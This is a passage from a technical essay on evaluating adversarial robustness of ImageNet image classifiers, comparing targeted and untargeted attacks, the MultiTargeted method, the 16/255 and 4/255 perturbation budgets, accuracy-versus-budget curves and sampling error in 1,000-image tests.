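| Plain, from Xie and colleagues | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 17.1% | 7.3% |
| Trained by Wang and Zhang | 63.9% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 19.8% | 7.4% |

Switching from random-target to untargeted attacks lowered the plain network's accuracy by 35.4 points at 10 steps and 34.4 points at 100. Increasing the steps from 10 to 100 lowered it by only about 10 points for either kind of attack. An untargeted attack with 10 steps lowered accuracy far more than a random-target attack with 2,000 steps, which left it at 39.2%.

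The 7.3% is only one point above the 6.3% that Qin and colleagues measured for the same network. Their attack used up to 4,000 gradients per image, 40 times as many, along with the other loss and optimizer. The attack's goal therefore accounts for nearly the whole drop on this network. Wang and Zhang didn't test the denoising network, but its results had been close to the plain network's in the random-target tests, so the same explanation probably holds for it.

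The second row shows that the attack's goal can also change which defense looks better. Wang and Zhang softened the training labels and trained their network with a two-step attack aimed at the most confusing class, meaning the wrong class that the network gives the highest probability. Their network was 15.1 points behind the plain one under the 100-step random-target attack but 0.1 points ahead under the untargeted attack.

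Wang and Zhang suggest two reasons for the reversal: Xie and colleagues trained on random-target attacks, the same kind they tested with, and used about ten times as much computation. The experiment can't separate their effects. But if the extra computation had produced general robustness, the plain network should also have led under the untargeted attack, so the match between training and testing is probably an important part of the explanation.

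### Reading the 38% success rate

The 38% success rate counts only images that got the target label, not those that got another wrong label. This is why it may look inconsistent with the accuracy figures of 42.6% and 7.5%. If the 38% and the 42.6% came from the same attack, images with other wrong labels would make up the remaining 19.4%. They came from different attacks, so this is only a rough guide.

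The loss that Qin and colleagues used for random targets makes this remainder harder to predict. For a target $r$, the loss is $z_r - z_y$, so the attack raises the target relative to the correct class but does not directly lower the other wrong classes. If the correct class is "husky", the target can end up above "husky" but below "malamute", and the image is then misclassified, but not as the target.

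The success rate also gives a rough minimum for the number of wrong classes an attacker can reach. Suppose that all 20 restarts for an image aim at the same randomly drawn class. The chance of success is then at most $r_i/999$, where $r_i$ is again the number of wrong classes reachable from image $i$. Therefore, apart from sampling error,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{r_i}{999} \;\ge\; 0.38$$

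An attacker can thus push the average image into at least about 380 wrong classes on the denoising network and about 400 on the plain one. This weakens the argument for using random targets to exclude trivial mistakes. Even the canines, one of the largest groups of similar labels on ImageNet, have only 130 classes, so an attacker at 16/255 must be able to cause many errors far worse than confusing two breeds.

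The blocks and the training still appear to have helped against a targeted attacker. The attack failed to produce the chosen label on 62% of images, even with 20 restarts. On an undefended network, a good targeted attack with the same budget can produce almost any label.

### Trying each wrong class in turn

The untargeted attack above follows whichever wrong class is leading at the moment, and that may be the wrong one to follow. Gowal and colleagues designed an attack called MultiTargeted to avoid this problem. It is untargeted, but it searches by means of a series of targeted runs:

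1. List the wrong classes, or only the $T$ highest-scoring ones to save time.
2. Take the first class $t$ on the list and start from a random point inside the budget.
3. Run PGD to maximize $z_t - z_y$, keeping $t$ fixed for the whole run.
4. Check the label after every step. If it is wrong, count the image as misclassified and stop, even if the label isn't $t$.
5. If the run fails, try again from new random points, and then go on to the next class.

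The image counts as correct only if every run fails.

The one-number example from the same paper, in which ordinary PGD finds the mistake half the time, shows how this helps. Let the attacker choose a number $u$ between −1 and 1. Class 0 is correct, and suppose that the two wrong classes compare with it as follows:

$$z_1 - z_0 = -0.5 + 0.3u, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -0.5 - 0.7u$$

The classifier makes a mistake when either difference is positive. The first difference is never positive, since its maximum is −0.2, at $u = 1$. The second reaches 0.2 at $u = -1$, so an adversarial example exists near the left end.

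An ordinary untargeted attack maximizes the larger of the two differences. To the right of zero, that is the difference for class 1, so half of the attack's starts fail, and two starts find the mistake only 75% of the time. MultiTargeted runs once for each class. The run for class 1 may fail, but the difference for class 2 rises in a straight line toward the left end, so the run for class 2 gets there from any starting point and the attack always succeeds.

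Ordinary PGD does much worse in a second example from Gowal and colleagues, where class 2 leads only in a small region at one end. With two starts, it succeeds 25% of the time, or about 13% per start.

### The guarantee for locally linear networks

The reasoning in the example carries over to images. Suppose that every logit is a linear function of the pixels throughout the allowed region, and let $w_t$ be the gradient of logit $t$. Leaving aside the limits of the pixel scale, the most that an attacker can do for class $t$ is

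$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\big[z_t(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big] = z_t(x)-z_y(x)+\varepsilon\,\|w_t-w_y\|_1$$

where the last term adds up the absolute differences between the two gradients over all pixel values. If the result is positive for any wrong class, the image has an adversarial example, and if it is negative for all of them, the image is robust. The gradient of each difference is the same everywhere, so PGD can climb to this maximum from any start, given enough steps. Gowal and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, MultiTargeted finds an optimal attack with one run per wrong class. That would be nine runs on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

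Ordinary untargeted PGD has no such guarantee, even on a linear network. It maximizes the largest of these differences, which can rise toward several corners of the allowed region, only some of which are misclassified. To measure how often this makes the attack fail, Gowal and colleagues drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes and a single input number. Among the inputs that an attacker could get misclassified, PGD with two starts succeeded on 96.16%. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. In tests with more classes, PGD again did worse when fewer wrong classes were reachable.

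This biases comparisons between defenses. If a defense reduces the number of reachable classes without making more images robust, testing with random targets directly inflates its measured robustness. An ordinary untargeted attack can also inflate it a little, because the attack is more likely to pursue a class it can't reach.

The guarantee doesn't hold for real networks, which aren't linear. Gowal and colleagues constructed cases with a non-convex search region in which ordinary PGD is the better attack. Ordinary PGD was also stronger on the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, whose outputs are far from linear, leaving 88.21% accuracy against 88.43% for MultiTargeted with the same number of gradients. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, which is much closer to linear, MultiTargeted was stronger, leaving 44.05% accuracy against 44.51% for ordinary PGD. MultiTargeted with a single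 restart per class was more effective there than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts.

The choice of attack can matter more than that. When Qin and colleagues switched from their untargeted attack to MultiTargeted, the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 55.3% to 49.8%. The accuracy of a network trained with their own method fell only from 55.0% to 52.8%, reversing the order of the two. They did not use MultiTargeted on ImageNet because going through all the classes could take several days even on 50 GPUs. With 999 classes, 20 restarts and 200 steps, the attack would need almost 4 million gradients for each image that the network still classified correctly.

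### Denoising under the MultiTargeted attack

Gowal and colleagues kept the test's computation manageable by targeting only the highest-scoring wrong classes. They attacked the plain and denoising networks at 16/255, along with a third network of their own, and gave ordinary PGD the same number of gradient evaluations for comparison. MultiTargeted was stronger than PGD on all three networks once it targeted at least two classes.

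The denoising network did better than the plain one against ordinary PGD, but the two did equally well against MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suggest that attacks can reach fewer classes on the denoising network, since it did better with random targets, and that ordinary PGD therefore did relatively badly against it.

They add in a footnote that this need not contradict Xie and colleagues, who looked at random-target attacks. A small example shows how a network can be more robust to those attacks without being more robust to untargeted ones. Suppose two networks are each robust on 6 of 100 images. On each of the other 94, an attacker can make the first network predict any of 400 wrong classes and the second any of 350. A perfect random-target attack then succeeds on about 38% of images for the first network and 33% for the second, while a perfect untargeted attack leaves both with 6%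 accuracy.

The retest by Qin and colleagues fits this reading. The denoising network led by 27 images out of 1,000 before their untargeted attack and by 12 images, or 1.2 points, after it. That lead is too small to support a claim about the architecture, and their attack was of the ordinary kind that may overstate the denoising network's robustness.

### Gains over undefended and plain networks

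The advantage over undefended networks is much clearer. Engstrom and colleagues had found that an undefended network has roughly 0% accuracy at 16/255 against attacks with or without a random target. Both networks from Xie and colleagues kept around 40% with random targets and 6% to 8% without. The untargeted figures are upper bounds, and a MultiTargeted attack on all 999 classes might lower them, but they come from attacks that used thousands of gradients per image.

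Dong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their benchmark. They ran untargeted white-box attacks on eight ImageNet models, including an undefended Inception v3 and networks with ensemble adversarial training and logit pairing. The denoising network did best. Its clean accuracy was 64.3% on their 1,000 randomly chosen images. They deliberately tested defenses outside their intended threat models and wrote that they didn't mean to contradict earlier results.

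But the benchmark doesn't show how much the denoising blocks contributed, because it didn't include a plain ResNet-152 with the same adversarial training. Dong and colleagues took the result as evidence that PGD-based adversarial training works on ImageNet. The figures from Xie and colleagues also support this, since the plain network was only a few points behind in every test they ran.

The evidence for the blocks is stronger against transfer attacks. Xie and colleagues took the five best attacks from the 2017 competition, raised the budget to 32/255, and counted an image as correct only if the network labeled it correctly under all five. The winning defense of 2017, which had averaged 95.3% in the competition, scored 0.04% in this test. The plain ResNet-152 scored 43.1%, and the version with four denoising blocks scored 46.4%. With four blocks but no filter, the network scored 44.1%, so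 the filter added 2.3 points. Networks with filters that average only over nearby positions scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, no real improvement over having no filter. With a denoising block after every residual block, accuracy rose to 49.5%.

A larger network of this kind then won the 2018 competition, which used the same all-or-nothing rule and the same budget. It scored 50.6% against 48 attacks that its developers hadn't seen, and the runner-up scored 40.8%. Although the budget was twice as large, these scores are far above 7.5% because the attackers didn't have the network's weights. The win also doesn't show that the blocks themselves helped, since nobody entered the same network without them.

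## Perturbation budgets of 16/255 and 4/255

Qin and colleagues measured 7.5% accuracy for the denoising network under untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255. They also trained networks for a budget of 4/255, which kept between 38.9% and 47.0% accuracy under untargeted attacks of that size. Researchers were using both budgets on ImageNet in 2019, with little evidence about how large a change a defense should withstand.

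### Where the two budgets came from

The limit of 16/255 comes from the 2016 study in which Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed adversarial images. They first attacked an undefended Inception v3 on all 50,000 validation images with budgets from 2/255 to 128/255. FGSM halved the model's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, reduced it little further up to 32/255, and brought it almost to zero at 128/255, where people couldn't recognize the images either. Iterative attacks caused more errors with much finer changes. For the rest of the study, the group used budgets of at most 16/255, because attacks already caused many errors there and people would see the changes only "as a small noise (if perceived at all)".

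*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) had already reached nearly the same number, estimating from a series of example images that FGSM-type perturbations become visible at about 15/255. Its estimate was about 100/255 for a different attack, which spreads its changes less evenly over the image.

Later projects kept the upper limit of 16/255. When Kurakin and colleagues brought adversarial training to ImageNet, they drew training budgets of up to 16/255. In the 2017 competition, Kurakin and colleagues gave each batch of 100 images a budget drawn at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. *CAAD 2018* (2018) explains that competition rules of this kind limit distortions to keep them visually imperceptible. The team with the winning defense trained its denoiser only on attacks at the top of that range, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level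 Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). Logit pairing and feature denoising later used 16/255 too, and in 2019 Qin and colleagues wrote that this budget had "become the norm" for ImageNet.

In the competition, 4/255 was the smallest of four settings, but it became more important when defenders turned to untargeted attacks. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), Shafahi, Xu and colleagues trained ImageNet networks for budgets from 2/255 to 7/255. They explained that researchers typically use smaller budgets for untargeted attacks because these attacks are harder to defend against. Qin and colleagues chose 4/255 for their main ImageNet result. In 2020, Croce and colleagues made it the L-infinity budget for every ImageNet entry on the *RobustBench* leaderboard, relying on thresholds "established in the literature". The reasons these groups gave support a small budget, but not 4/255 in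 particular.

### Why a budget works in two directions

For image $i$ and wrong class $t$, let $d_{i,t}$ be the smallest budget with which an attacker can make the classifier predict $t$. The attacker only needs the easiest wrong class, so

$$\text{robust accuracy at } \varepsilon = \text{share of images with } \min_t d_{i,t} > \varepsilon$$

If the classifier gets an image wrong without any attack, the smallest budget that causes an error is zero. Raising $\varepsilon$ can only remove images from the count of those classified correctly under attack.

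A defender can therefore make a result look better by choosing a larger budget, which makes the claim stronger, or a smaller one, which raises the percentage. The claim is stronger at a larger budget because 40% robust accuracy at 16/255 guarantees at least 40% at 4/255, while the reverse doesn't hold. The 2016 network with one-step adversarial training had 29.1% accuracy under an iterative attack at 2/255 and 1.5% at 16/255, so the choice of budget alone could change its score almost twentyfold.

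The budget also affects how much the attacker's goal matters. The husky photograph in the logit-pairing example has logits of 12 for "husky", 9 for "malamute" and 1 for "teapot". If each 1/255 of budget lets the attacker close the gap to any chosen class by one logit, "malamute" needs slightly more than 3/255 and "teapot" slightly more than 11/255. An untargeted attack therefore succeeds at both 4/255 and 16/255, while an attack aimed at "teapot" reaches its target only at 16/255. Most of the 999 wrong classes have logits closer to that of "teapot" than to that of "malamute", so at a small budget a random-target attack should rarely reach its target, even on images where an untargeted attack easily causes a misclassification.

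### Untargeted and random-target attacks at 4/255

Qin and colleagues found just this pattern. Their own defense, local linearity regularization, adds two penalties to the ordinary training loss $L(x)$:

$$L(x) + \lambda\,\gamma + \mu\,\big|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)\big|, \qquad \gamma = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

The term $\gamma$ is the largest error, over all perturbations within the budget, of a linear approximation of the loss based on its gradient at $x$. The last term is the size of the change in loss that this approximation gives for $\delta$, the perturbation with the largest error.

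They trained three ResNet-152 networks for 4/255, including their own versions of plain adversarial training and feature denoising. They then ran the same attacks as at 16/255 on the first 1,000 test images:

| Network trained for 4/255 | Attack steps in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted | Success rate, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
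| With denoising | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| Local linearity | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |

The untargeted attack lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 29.5 points. The random-target attack reached its target on five of 1,000 images, despite 20 restarts per image. The last column alone would make all three networks look almost invulnerable.

The random-target success rates don't rank the networks properly either. The local-linearity network classified 81 more images correctly than the denoising network under untargeted attack, yet the two have the same random-target success rate. In another run, Qin and colleagues left out the last penalty and kept only $\gamma$. That network's accuracy under untargeted attack was 41.3%, slightly better than with ordinary adversarial training, but its random-target success rate was nearly four times as high, at 1.9%.

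Training with local linearity regularization was also faster, taking 7 hours on 128 of Google's TPU chips compared with 36 hours for adversarial training. It led adversarial training by 7.3 points at 4/255 but had no lead at 16/255. The budget also mattered for denoising, which had a small lead at 16/255 but trailed by eight images at 4/255.

### "Free" adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues wanted to make adversarial training affordable. PGD training needs a separate backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, for every attack step. Their "free" method uses each backward pass twice:

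1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images and run one backward pass, which gives the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
2. Update the weights with one gradient and the perturbation with the sign of the other, then clip the perturbation to the budget.
3. Repeat this $m$ times on the same batch, so that the perturbation builds up over several steps.
4. Move to the next batch and start from the perturbation left over from the last one.

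To keep the total computation constant, they went through the training set only $1/m$ as many times. Training a ResNet-50 took about two days on four GPUs, while Xie and colleagues had used 128 GPUs for a much larger network.

Both training and testing used untargeted attacks. Each defended network in the next table faced the budget it was trained for, and all the free networks used $m = 4$, which worked best:

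| Network | Budget | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 2/255 | 76.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, free | 2/255 | 64.4% | 43.5% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50, free | 4/255 | 60.2% | 32.8% | 31.8% |
| ResNet-50, two-step PGD training | 4/255 | 64.1% | 37.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-152, free | 4/255 | 64.4% | 37.0% | 36.0% |

Doubling the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered the accuracy under attack of the ResNet-50 trained with free training by 11.6 points. The network kept 67% of its clean accuracy at 2/255 and 53% at 4/255. Shafahi and colleagues found that free training improved accuracy under attack at every budget from 2/255 to 7/255, but that robust networks became hard to train at large budgets.

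A budget of 2/255 is still a meaningful test. The undefended network had almost no accuracy left at that budget, and Uesato and colleagues had earlier reduced the accuracy of three published ImageNet defenses to below 1% at the same budget.

Small budgets also made the results depend less on the number of attack steps. Shafahi and colleagues used steps of 1/255, so ten steps could cross the allowed interval at 4/255, which is 8/255 wide. At 16/255 the interval is 32/255 wide, and ten steps of that size could not cross it. Going from 10 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by 0.1 points at 2/255 and by 1.0 at 4/255. The same change lowered accuracy by 9.8 points for the plain ResNet-152 that Wang and Zhang attacked at 16/255. The comparison is rough because the networks differ.

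The abstract of "Adversarial Training for Free!" reports "40% accuracy against PGD attacks" without a perturbation budget, though the body of the paper states the budget for its ImageNet results. The figure is correct at 2/255, but none of the networks in the table reached 40% at 4/255. Shafahi and colleagues also called their results competitive with logit pairing and feature denoising, although the published figures for those defenses came from targeted attacks at 16/255.

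### Large budgets went with random targets

The main results of these defenses show how budget and goal changed together:

| Defense | Budget | Attacker's goal | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing (Kannan and colleagues) | 16/255 | Targeted | 27.9% |
| Feature denoising (Xie and colleagues) | 16/255 | Random target | 55.7% |
| Free training (Shafahi and colleagues) | 2/255 | Untargeted | 43.4% |
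| Local linearity (Qin and colleagues) | 4/255 | Untargeted | 47.0% |

A random-target attack at 16/255 and an untargeted attack at 4/255 can easily give similar percentages. Ordinary PGD adversarial training of a ResNet-152 gives about 40% accuracy in both settings. The network from Xie and colleagues kept 39.2% under their 2,000-step random-target attack at 16/255, and the one from Qin and colleagues kept 39.7% under an untargeted attack at 4/255. The last column alone therefore doesn't show that ImageNet defenses got worse between feature denoising and local linearity, though a reader might think so.

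The other two combinations give extreme results. An untargeted attack at 16/255 left 6.3% accuracy, and a random-target attack at 4/255 succeeded on only 0.5% of images. When every network scores close to zero, or every attack fails, it's hard to tell whether a new design helps. That may be partly why each goal ended up with its own budget, without anyone intending to mislead. Readers are still misled, however, because a large budget makes a test sound severe even if random targets have made it much easier.

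Some attack researchers also use a larger budget for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) used 16/255 for untargeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones. Wang and Zhang were an exception among defenders because they reported untargeted results at 16/255 for their own network.

### Can people see a change of 16/255?

Qin and colleagues suspected that the low accuracies at 16/255 were due more to the budget than to the defenses. In images from an attack on their own network, they saw what looked like parts of other objects on top of the originals. In a photograph of a bobsled, the attack had removed the curb beside the track and added faint pictures to the white background. They argued that these perturbations did not meet the requirement that adversarial perturbations be imperceptible.

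This doesn't necessarily contradict the "small noise" that Kurakin and colleagues described in 2016, because they attacked an undefended network. Attacks on robust networks tend to produce more meaningful patterns. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 30/255, the altered images looked like the classes the networks mistook them for. A budget limits how much each pixel can change but not the pattern of the changes, so a 16/255 perturbation can look like grain when computed against one network and like a faint object when computed against another.

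Measurements on other kinds of images suggest that 16/255 is often visible:

- *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) asked 36 people to compare original and altered images side by side, on a scale from 1 (no perceptible difference) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating was below 2 for budgets up to 8/255 and above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255.
- *RAID* (2025) measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. It averaged 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255.
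- *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) found that, on a learned measure of visual difference, an attack at 8/255 changed images about as much as cropping two pixels and resizing. A minority of the changes were visible on close inspection.

Papers still disagree about how large a perturbation can be before people notice it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) concluded from trials with human viewers that even 8/255 may be too easy to notice, while *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) called 16/255 barely detectable on CIFAR-10. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that small changes affect human viewers as well as networks.

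A perturbation can be visible without changing the correct label, though. The definition of robust accuracy requires only that the correct label stays correct, and Croce and colleagues give the same standard for choosing a budget. A person would probably still call the altered bobsled a bobsled. A budget of 16/255 also doesn't make the task impossible, as a budget of half the pixel range does. With 16/255, an attacker can turn two photographs into the same image only if the photographs differ by no more than 32/255 in every pixel value, and photographs of different objects will almost always differ by more than that somewhere.

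Visible changes matter if the attacker has to avoid notice, for example when a person checks the images. An attack at 16/255 is still a threat if nobody looks at the images, or if a viewer would dismiss the change as poor image quality. Visibility is therefore a good reason to report results at smaller budgets as well, but a classifier that mislabels a recognizable bobsled is still making an error.

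### Any fixed budget is a convention

Researchers often choose a budget because others have used it. *SORA* (2026) uses 8/255 for most of its datasets, "similar to all previous works", but 3/255 for grayscale images of tissue, where a larger change might alter the correct label. A reasonable limit therefore depends on the dataset, and probably on the individual image.

The usual budget also still depends on whether researchers are testing an attack or a defense. A larger budget makes attacks look more effective and defenses less so. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which tests transfer attacks on commercial models that process text and images, uses 16/255 by default. The average success rate was 60.0% at 16/255 and 4.0% at 4/255.

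A shared convention stops each group from choosing the budget that suits its own method. A small budget is also useful for ruling defenses out. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient, and a classifier that fails at 4/255 must also fail at 16/255. But a good score at 4/255 doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls at larger budgets.

### Curves of accuracy against budget

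Dong and colleagues therefore recommended plotting accuracy over a range of budgets. For each image, they searched for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeded, first in coarse steps and then by repeatedly halving the interval. The accuracy at any budget is the share of images for which the attack needed a larger one. This is the formula given earlier, with the smallest budget found by the attack in place of the true minimum.

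An invented example with five images shows what a single point can hide. The numbers in the second column are the smallest budgets for a successful untargeted attack, in units of 1/255:

| Classifier | Smallest budgets | Clean accuracy | At 4/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 3, 6, 20 | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| B | 0, 0, 7, 7, 7 | 60% | 60% | 0% |

Classifier B looks better at 4/255 and A looks better at 16/255. Both results are correct. Curves covering all perturbation budgets would show that B's accuracy stays level up to 7/255 and then drops to zero, while A's declines gradually.

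Dong and colleagues found that two defenses swapped rank as the perturbation budget grew. On CIFAR-10, they compared the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness. Under an iterative attack at 8/255, TRADES had 56.8% accuracy and the other network had 48.3%. TRADES still led at about 13/255 but trailed at about 38/255.

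On ImageNet, the denoising network did best of their eight models under untargeted white-box attack, but its clean accuracy was 64.3%, against 78.0% for the undefended network. Since the undefended network is more accurate at a budget of zero, the two accuracy curves must cross at some small budget. A test at 16/255 alone shows how much the defense helps under a strong attack, but not the budget below which it lowers accuracy.

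Dong and colleagues also plotted curves for targeted attacks, with one randomly drawn wrong class per image. Plotting both goals over the same budgets separates the effect of the attack's goal from the effect of its budget, which the defense papers had changed together. In the husky example, the untargeted attack succeeds from a budget of about 3/255, while the attack targeting "teapot" succeeds only from about 11/255.

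Kurakin and colleagues tested each budget separately, which allowed their network's accuracy under the one-step attack to rise with the budget. Dong and colleagues' method also corrects this error. If an attack gets an image misclassified at 2/255, they count it as misclassified at every larger budget, so the curve can never rise.

A curve still overstates robustness if the attack behind it is too weak. Dong and colleagues ran their iterative white-box attacks for 20 steps at each budget, while Engstrom and colleagues allowed 1,000 in their attack on logit pairing. The curve for logit pairing is therefore probably too high over much of its range.

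*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* condenses each curve into one number, the area under it up to a maximum budget. If $D_i$ is the smallest successful budget for image $i$ and $c$ is the maximum, then

$$\int_0^{c} \text{accuracy}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(D_i, c)$$

The area is the average budget an attacker needs, with the budget for each image capped at $c$. Of the two invented classifiers, B has the larger area with a cap of 8/255 (4.2 against 3.6), and A has the larger area with a cap of 16/255 (5.2 against 4.2). The paper reports areas for two caps, 16/255 and 30/255, because choosing a maximum budget is also a matter of judgment.

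## Testing on a thousand images

Qin and colleagues measured their ImageNet results on 1,000 photographs, so each photograph counts for a tenth of a percentage point. The denoising network's 1.2-point lead over the plain one at 16/255 amounts to twelve photographs, and another thousand might have given a different result. This error is random and can raise or lower the figures, while other ways of choosing the test images always raise them.

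### Why testers used fewer images

A strong attack takes a lot of computation. The untargeted attack that Qin and colleagues ran needs up to 4,000 gradients per image, or up to 4 million for 1,000 images and 200 million for the whole validation set. They cited computational constraints for stopping at 1,000 images, and even with that many, an attack targeting every class was too slow for them.

Athalye and colleagues and Dong and colleagues each drew 1,000 validation images at random, while Qin and colleagues took the first 1,000. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* used 10,000, ten from each class. Xie and colleagues used all 50,000 to test feature denoising. On CIFAR-10, where the images are tiny, the Athalye, Dong and Qin groups all used the full test set.

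A tester with limited computing power has to choose between more images and more steps. For example, 5 million gradients are enough for 100 steps on all 50,000 images or 2,000 steps on 2,500 images. Against the denoising network, Xie and colleagues' 100-step attack left 45.5% accuracy and their 2,000-step attack left 42.6%. Running 100 steps on every image would therefore give a very precise figure that is at least 2.9 points too high. Running 2,000 steps on the smaller set would give about 42.6%, with a typical sampling error of one point, so it is the better use of the computation here.

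### The size of the sampling error

If a network's true accuracy under some attack is $p$, and a tester runs the attack on $n$ randomly chosen images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of such samples give a figure within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. The table shows that range for two true accuracies:

| Images | SE at 50% | 95% range at 50% | SE at 7.5% | 95% range at 7.5% |
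|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 40.2–59.8% | 2.6 points | 2.3–12.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 46.9–53.1% | 0.8 points | 5.9–9.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 48.6–51.4% | 0.4 points | 6.8–8.2% |
| 50,000 | 0.2 points | 49.6–50.4% | 0.1 points | 7.3–7.7% |

Going from 1,000 images to 50,000 takes 50 times as much computation and makes the error about seven times smaller. (A tester who cares only about those particular 50,000 photographs has no sampling error at all after testing every one. The last row is about how well the result carries over to other photographs of the same kind.)

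The formula is unreliable near zero. If no image survives the attack, it gives a standard error of zero, even though the true accuracy could be higher than zero. A network with a true accuracy of 0.3% would have no survivors among 1,000 images only about 5% of the time, so a result of 0 out of 1,000 makes anything above 0.3% unlikely. For 0 out of 100, the limit is about 3%. A hundred images with no survivors are therefore plenty to refute a claim of 27.9%, and Athalye and colleagues had more than enough images for the defenses they broke completely. Ranking two defenses that both partly work takes many more images.

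Running more attacks on the same images doesn't substitute for more images. In the final round of the 2017 competition, Kurakin and colleagues scored each defense on about 725,000 altered images, all made from the same 5,000 photographs. If those tests were independent, a score near 91% would have a standard error of about 0.03 points. If every attack gave the same result on a given photograph, the standard error would be about 0.4 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between these values, as is the 0.14-point gap between fourth and fifth place.

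### Two differences measured on 1,000 images

The standard error of a difference between two independent samples of $n$ images is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

At 16/255, Qin and colleagues measured 7.5% for the denoising network and 6.3% for the plain one. The difference of 1.2 points has a standard error of 1.1 points, so its 95% interval runs from −1.0 to 3.4 points. The denoising blocks might help a little, do nothing or do slight harm. For a difference of this size, the test would need about 3,400 images per network for the interval to exclude zero.

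At 4/255, local linearity regularization scored 47.0% and ordinary adversarial training scored 39.7%. The difference is 7.3 points, with a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 11.6 points. It is very unlikely to be due to the choice of images, although its size is quite uncertain.

### Comparing networks on the same images

These calculations treat the two samples as independent, but Qin and colleagues tested every network on the same 1,000 photographs. That helps, because an unusually easy set of photographs raises both scores. Only the photographs on which the networks disagree affect the difference. If $b$ photographs survive the attack only on the first network and $c$ only on the second, the lead is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

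$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The denoising network got 75 photographs right under attack and the plain network got 63. How convincing that is depends on how many of them were the same photographs:

| Both right | Only denoising right | Only plain right | SE of the 1.2-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 12 | 0 | 0.3 points |
| 40 | 35 | 23 | 0.8 points |
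| 0 | 75 | 63 | 1.2 points |

In the first row, the lead would be strong evidence that the denoising network is more robust to this attack, but in the other two it could easily be chance. Qin and colleagues give only the totals, so a reader can't tell which row is closest to the real results. The two networks have nearly the same design and training, which suggests that many of the same images survived on both, so the lead may be real. A list of the surviving images would show the overlap without the need for another attack.

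The result at 4/255 doesn't depend on how many surviving photographs the two networks have in common. Even if they shared none, the standard error would be 2.9 points, and the 7.3-point lead would be 2.5 times that.

Clean accuracy provides a real check on both the sample and the benefit of pairing, because Xie and colleagues had measured the same two networks on all 50,000 images:

| Clean accuracy | First 1,000 | All 50,000 | Difference |
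|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.1% | 62.3% | +1.8 points |
| With denoising | 66.8% | 65.3% | +1.5 points |
| Lead of denoising | 2.7 points | 3.0 points | −0.3 points |

Each figure in the first column has a standard error of 1.5 points, so both networks did about one standard error better than expected, which is ordinary. The first 1,000 photographs seem slightly easier than average, but they were easier for both networks, and the lead hardly changed.

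The check also matters because the first 1,000 images aren't a random sample. Using them lets anyone repeat the test on the same images, but it works only if the images' order is unrelated to their content. If a program read the validation images from folders sorted by class, the first 1,000 would cover only 20 of the 1,000 classes. The clean accuracies show no sign of such a problem, but the sample could still respond unusually to attacks.

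### Leaving out misclassified images

A random subset is as likely to make a defense look slightly worse as slightly better. This is no longer true if the tester first removes the images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The test then measures the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack, which is 100% minus the untargeted success rate. Multiplying this share by clean accuracy gives accuracy under attack, as long as the removed images would have stayed wrong.

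Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, tested a defense that randomly replaces some pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. They drew 1,000 random validation images and kept only the 76% that an undefended ResNet-50 classified correctly. They reasoned that an attacker can return a misclassified image unchanged, so such an image provides no information about the attack or the defense. They disclosed both the selection and the 76% figure.

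Their best result was 98.0% under an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Over all the images, that is about 0.76 × 98.0% = 74.5%, unless the defense happened to correct some of the images they had removed. The 81.5% they reported under FGSM becomes about 62%. Selecting the images therefore added some 20 points to each figure. The attacks were also computed without taking the defense into account, which favored the defense further.

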